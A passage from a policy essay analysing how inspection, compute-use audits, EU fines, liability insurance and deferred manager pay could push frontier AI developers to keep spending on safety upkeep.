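Inspection gives developers a reason to spend on upkeep sooner, since they may have to answer for a gap before it causes harm. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

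People with access inside a company can notice things that a published report would leave out, such as a backlog of unread alerts. But they can lose much of their influence if the company controls what outsiders learn. For example, even a narrow redaction could remove the only figure that shows how long a filter was off. Amodei wants the law to require this access at every frontier developer, which would also prevent a company from withdrawing it after a critical report.

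Government testing can be just as opaque. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to share its framework for vetting new models only with participating companies. Customers and investors then can't tell what a model was tested for, so they can't reward a developer for doing well.

### Checking where computing power goes

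Any minimum share requires somebody to verify how developers use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a four-step method:

1. The developer logs every task its chips perform, with details such as who ran it, on which model and for how long.
2. AI systems and staff sort the tasks into categories. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capability work.
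3. The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of its errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen want developers to publish these figures where false statements carry legal liability, such as in financial reports, which would give executives a strong reason to check the numbers themselves. Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too easy to cheat, but argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if a developer tried to evade them.

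A 6% error would be small enough to enforce a limit on capability research, but perhaps too large to protect upkeep. In one of their example reports, capability research takes 64% of computing power and the classifiers that check for misuse take 4%. If the error means six percentage points of the total, a developer could switch off all its classifiers and the change would be smaller than the error. Auditors would need to check upkeep separately, for example by sending test attacks through the classifiers. Upkeep that uses little computing power, such as reading transcripts, would also not show up in the logs.

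### Fines, lawsuits and insurance

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion saves €200 million a year by neglecting upkeep. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so neglect saves money on average unless the yearly chance of that fine is above about 13%. A regulator that rarely inspects would not deter this developer. Losing access to the European market would cost it much more than the fine, but a regulator may hesitate to take away a product that millions of people use.

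The law may also exclude some of the most important upkeep. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption covers the companies' internal tests, where OpenAI's monitoring failed. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month.

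Liability makes developers pay for harm after it occurs, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $200 billion. Spending $500 million a year on upkeep would halve that chance and prevent $1 billion a year in expected damage. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so the upkeep would reduce its own expected losses by just $100 million a year, and it won't spend $500 million to do that.

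Now suppose the law makes the developer insure itself for $100 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The yearly premium is $1 billion without the upkeep and $500 million with it. The upkeep now saves the developer $500 million a year in premiums and $100 million in reduced risk to its own assets, for a total of $600 million, which is more than the upkeep costs. Insurance also turns a rare, late loss into a yearly bill, which reduces the temptation to postpone upkeep.

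Insurance encourages spending on upkeep only if insurers can distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Otherwise they have to charge them all the same rate, as US deposit insurance did with banks, and developers get no discount for upkeep. Insurers have no long record of AI disasters to base prices on, so they would depend heavily on inspection. They might also refuse to cover catastrophes.

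### Paying managers later

A manager who skips retesting may collect a bonus for the savings and leave before anything goes wrong. Suppose the bonus is $1 million, and the resulting fault has a 5% chance of being discovered within one year and a 30% chance within five. If the company withholds the bonus for one year and cancels it if the fault is discovered in that time, the manager's expected loss is $50,000. If the company withholds it for five years, the expected loss is $300,000.

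Deferring managers' pay follows the same principle as breeding only from older flies, but managers can hide their failures. With $1 million at stake, a manager has a good reason not to search old records for incidents. A company could reduce this problem by paying the full bonus when managers promptly report faults they find themselves, and cutting it when somebody else finds the fault later. The delay also has to be long enough for faults to be discovered. Anthropic took 11 months to discover that its contractors' filters were off, so a bonus deferred for six months would have been paid before anyone knew to reduce it.

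Deferring managers' pay does little to raise spending on upkeep if they expect the company to fail or AI to transform the economy before the payment is due. They may then care about little except this year's salary.

### Less outside danger and cheaper upkeep

A common minimum for upkeep spending can reduce the danger each developer faces from its rivals' neglect. In the toy model of repair, two developers endangered each other and both ended up spending 50% on upkeep. A rule that made both spend at least 75% would raise each developer's lifetime output by 45%. Each would still prefer to cut its own upkeep to 67% while the other kept to the rule, so even a rule that benefits both needs enforcement.

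Other ways of protecting developers, such as guaranteed funding or long government contracts, are less promising. They should raise spending on upkeep in a crowded market but may have no effect in an expanding one. They could even encourage neglect if developers expect to be rescued after an accident they caused.

Governments or industry bodies could also make upkeep cheaper by paying for shared tests and monitoring tools. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could help them avoid duplicating work. However, developers may use part of the benefit to move faster. In Gan's race model, this extra speed offset 26% to 34% of the safety gain. Cheaper tools therefore work best alongside a limit on speed or a fixed schedule of checks.

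### Paperwork, large companies and foreign rivals

Critics of such rules can point out that companies will do whatever the inspector counts. Dean and Larsen accept that a developer could move capability research to outside computers or classify it as something else without lying outright. Random sampling makes this harder. Inspectors can also measure the results of upkeep instead of the hours spent on it, for instance by planting violations to see whether they are caught. They would have to keep changing these tests, or developers would prepare for them and neglect everything else.

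Rules can also favour large companies. An audit that costs $20 million takes 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Lawmakers can exempt companies that don't train frontier models, and a required minimum share of computing power at least scales with a company's size. In Gan's race model, having fewer developers lowers the danger, but customers might pay higher prices as a result. Gan therefore distinguishes agreements on safety and pace from agreements on prices or output, and notes that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

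In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related objection to Amodei's plans, arguing that the company now leading AI development should not help decide how fast everyone proceeds. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A limit set and enforced by a public agency would largely address that objection.

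The hardest objection to a national rule is that it does not bind foreign rivals. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

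This objection is much weaker against a minimum for upkeep than against a long pause. In Gan's race model, moving one percentage point of computing power out of capability research delays the end of an 18-month takeoff period by only about three days. One point is a quarter of what the misuse classifiers use in Dean and Larsen's example. If some of that point went into security, it would also make the developer's models harder for a foreign rival to steal.
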